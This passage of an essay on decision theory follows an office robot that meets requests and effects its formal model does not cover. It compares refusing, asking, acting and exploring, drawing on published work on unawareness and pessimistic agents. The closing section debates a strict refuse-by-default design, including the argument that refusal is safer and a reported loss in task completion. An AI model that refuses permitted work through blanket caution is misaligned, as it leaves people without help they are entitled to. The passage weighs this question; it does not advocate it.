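| A: take box1 into the locked archive | No plan exists, so the robot can't act. Asking beats refusing if someone can unlock the door with a chance above 20%. | Ask someone to unlock it, or refuse with the reason |
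| B: fetch an umbrella from the kitchen | Asking where it is costs 4. If a search costs 3 and succeeds with a chance of 60%, searching costs 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. | Ask, or search if nobody can answer |
| C: water the plant | Moving it to the kitchen is almost certainly wrong and costs nearly 100. Asking what "water" means has q = 0 and costs 12. | Refuse, and record the gap for a modeller |
| D: deliver box1 | The known chance of error is about 1%, so acting costs 1. | Act, and dirty the rug |

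A fallback can be better than a refusal if part of the request is useful on its own. When LookOut couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing an hour. Horvitz recommends "doing less" in such cases because it leaves the user less to undo. Delivering box1 but leaving the plant is a similar fallback.

The response to Request D is wrong, and better estimates of the listed losses wouldn't correct it. Calculating an expected loss requires a list of outcomes, with a probability and a loss for each, and mud on the rug isn't on the list. Chow's rule also assumes that all the categories are known beforehand. The agent lacks this information outside the model, where it most needs help with its decision.

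### A catch-all outcome

One option is to add "something else" to the list of possible outcomes. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give a formal theory of people who know that their picture of the world may be incomplete. In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines. Each may succeed, fail or have some unforeseen effect, which gives nine combinations, but only the four without an unforeseen effect can be fully described. The theory assigns the unforeseen effect a utility, which is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone who finds it exciting.

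A cautious designer could give the robot a catch-all outcome with a loss of 1,000 and a probability k. The expected loss from acting is then 100e + 1,000k. For a routine delivery with e = 1%, a k of 0.1% raises the expected loss from 1 to 2, and the robot still acts. A k of 1% raises it to 11, and the robot refuses. It also won't ask unless the question would reveal the unforeseen problem, because acting on the answer carries the same risk. If k is the same for every action, the robot will either refuse all its deliveries or ignore the unknown in nearly all of them.

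The robot could instead estimate k from experience. After thousands of deliveries along one route without damage, k is probably very low there. A new route has no such record, so the robot would be more careful on it. But muddy wheels on a familiar route wouldn't raise its estimate, because the model has no feature for them.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that a catch-all is well defined. "None of the above" means everything left over from the set of all possibilities, and an agent that can't describe some of those possibilities has no access to that set. Steele and Stefánsson concede that people can hold beliefs about things they can't describe exactly, but reject the argument that rationality requires a catch-all. Robot designers face a more practical difficulty in choosing the numbers. Karni and Vierø derive the utility of the unknown from a person's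 choices, which doesn't show what value a robot should use.

### Pessimism and deferring to a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give their agent many possible models of the world instead of a single catch-all number. The agent starts with the most probable model and adds the next most probable until the set covers, say, 95% of its belief. It then finds the behaviour whose worst result across these models is best. If it estimates that a mentor, such as a person, would do sufficiently better, it lets the mentor choose the action.

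"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that, with a probability as high as the designer likes, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause an event that has never happened before, so if such an event happens, the agent's mentor caused it. The designer doesn't have to describe the event in advance, but it must belong to a broad class fixed beforehand. The agent also asks the mentor less and less often, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

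The proof requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and a robot whose only model has no rugs does not meet that requirement. A large enough collection of models would include the true world, but the calculations would then be intractable. The theorem also protects only against first occurrences. If a person has already sent the robot across the rug with muddy wheels, the theorem no longer rules out a second time.

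### Exploring for missing actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies an agent that knows its list of possible actions may be incomplete. The paper extends the Markov decision process with an "explore" action, which leaves the state of the world unchanged but may reveal a new action. D(j, t) is the probability that the t-th attempt to explore reveals a new action after all the earlier ones have failed, when j actions remain undiscovered.

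Whether the agent can learn to act almost optimally depends mainly on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … If the sum is infinite, it can. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there are cases in which no method works. For example, let D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The probability that t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

If the chance of success falls quickly with each attempt, the agent may never find the missing action, even if it knows that exactly one is missing and how valuable it is. For example, the probability that it has not yet found the action can be 75% after one attempt and about 55% after ten, and never fall to 50%. If each attempt has a constant 1% chance of success, 459 attempts are enough for a 99% chance of finding it. Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm, URMAX, that explores each state often enough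 to find any missing action with high probability and then stops exploring.

The expected-loss comparison can also include exploring. If an attempt adds a loss of 2 and success avoids one refusal, exploring is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds 20%, the same threshold as for asking a question. If success would avoid 100 refusals, a chance above 0.2% is enough. This is a reason to look for missing actions even when a single request doesn't justify the effort.

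The assumption that exploring changes nothing is reasonable for a chess player thinking about a move, but not for a robot trying out new arm movements in an office. A formally constrained agent may not try an undefined action at all, but it could explore by asking a modeller or testing movements in a simulator. Halpern and colleagues recommend that engineers design the actions when automatic discovery would take too long. They leave open what an agent should do when it can't learn to act almost optimally.

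### Revising probabilities after a discovery

Once someone tells the robot about the mud, it needs to adjust its old probabilities to make room for a new outcome. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose lowering the old probabilities while keeping the ratios between them the same.

Suppose the robot gave a correct delivery a probability of 97% and a delivery to the wrong room 3%. With a loss of 100 for the wrong room, acting had an expected loss of 3, so the robot didn't ask. It now learns that it may dirty the rug and gives this a probability of 10%. The rule keeps the old probabilities in the ratio 97 to 3, so they shrink to 87.3% and 2.7%, but it doesn't determine the 10%. If a dirty rug also has a loss of 100, the expected loss from acting rises to 12.7, and the robot should ask.

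Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who had said they would be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, although both were among the original possibilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by separating two steps. The agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to cover them, and a rule such as Karni and Vierø's applies only to the second step.

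For the office robot, when the two methods start matters more than the dispute over ratios. Both start after a discovery, so neither could have kept the robot off the rug the first time.

### The dispute over defaults

If an agent can't estimate the risk of going beyond its model, its designer has to choose a default. One view is that it should do nothing its model doesn't cover, because the guarantee is the reason for building such an agent. People who see this robot move know it is following a verified plan, but if exceptions were allowed, they would have to check each action. The robot also can't show that an action outside its model has less than a 10% chance of error, the level below which acting is better than refusing. If it refuses, the person can still look for another solution.

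The opposing view is that such an agent is useless in an open world, because people bring in new objects and have new wishes every day and modellers can't keep up. In the LEANGUARD tests, default deny with read-only permissions cut the share of tasks completed by about three quarters, although that depended on how narrow the permissions were. Refusals can also do harm, since someone may injure themselves carrying a box the robot refused to lift, or get tired of refusals and switch to an agent with no checks. On this view, the robot should attempt the task and make clear that its guarantee doesn't apply.

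Under the illustrative losses, the two sides would have to agree on e, the chance of error when the robot acts on a request outside its model. Refusing 100 such requests gives a loss of 1,000, and acting on all of them gives an expected loss of 10,000e, so the two policies are equal at e = 10%. At 5%, the expected loss from acting is half the loss from refusing, and at 30% it is three times as large. Nobody can measure e for requests that people haven't yet thought of, so the size of the worst mistake is a better guide. If the loss from a mistake is only 10, acting is never worse than refusing, but if it is 1,000, e has to stay below 1% for acting to be better.

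Taken literally, the strict view would also rule out Request D, because the plan for it changes a rug that the model doesn't cover. Every physical action has some effect outside the model, so a robot that avoided all such effects could never move. The strict view therefore has to mean that the robot takes no undefined action, which doesn't protect against unmodelled effects of defined actions. A strict robot should also tell people that its guarantee doesn't cover those effects.

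If the agent withdraws the guarantee, it must give a warning before it acts, and the person it warns must be entitled to accept the risk. For example, someone who wants a box quickly may not mind mud on a colleague's rug, but the risk is the colleague's to accept. If warnings are frequent, people will probably stop paying attention to them.

The strict default seems right for actions that can't be undone and for any action whose effects the agent can't predict. A rulebook could allow exceptions when the robot uses a defined action, someone can reverse the result, and the people who would bear the loss agree. Under these rules, the robot could warn a colleague that it doesn't know what is in an unlisted parcel before carrying the parcel to the office. It couldn't tip a watering can over a plant next to a computer, even if the person who asked had heard the warning and agreed.
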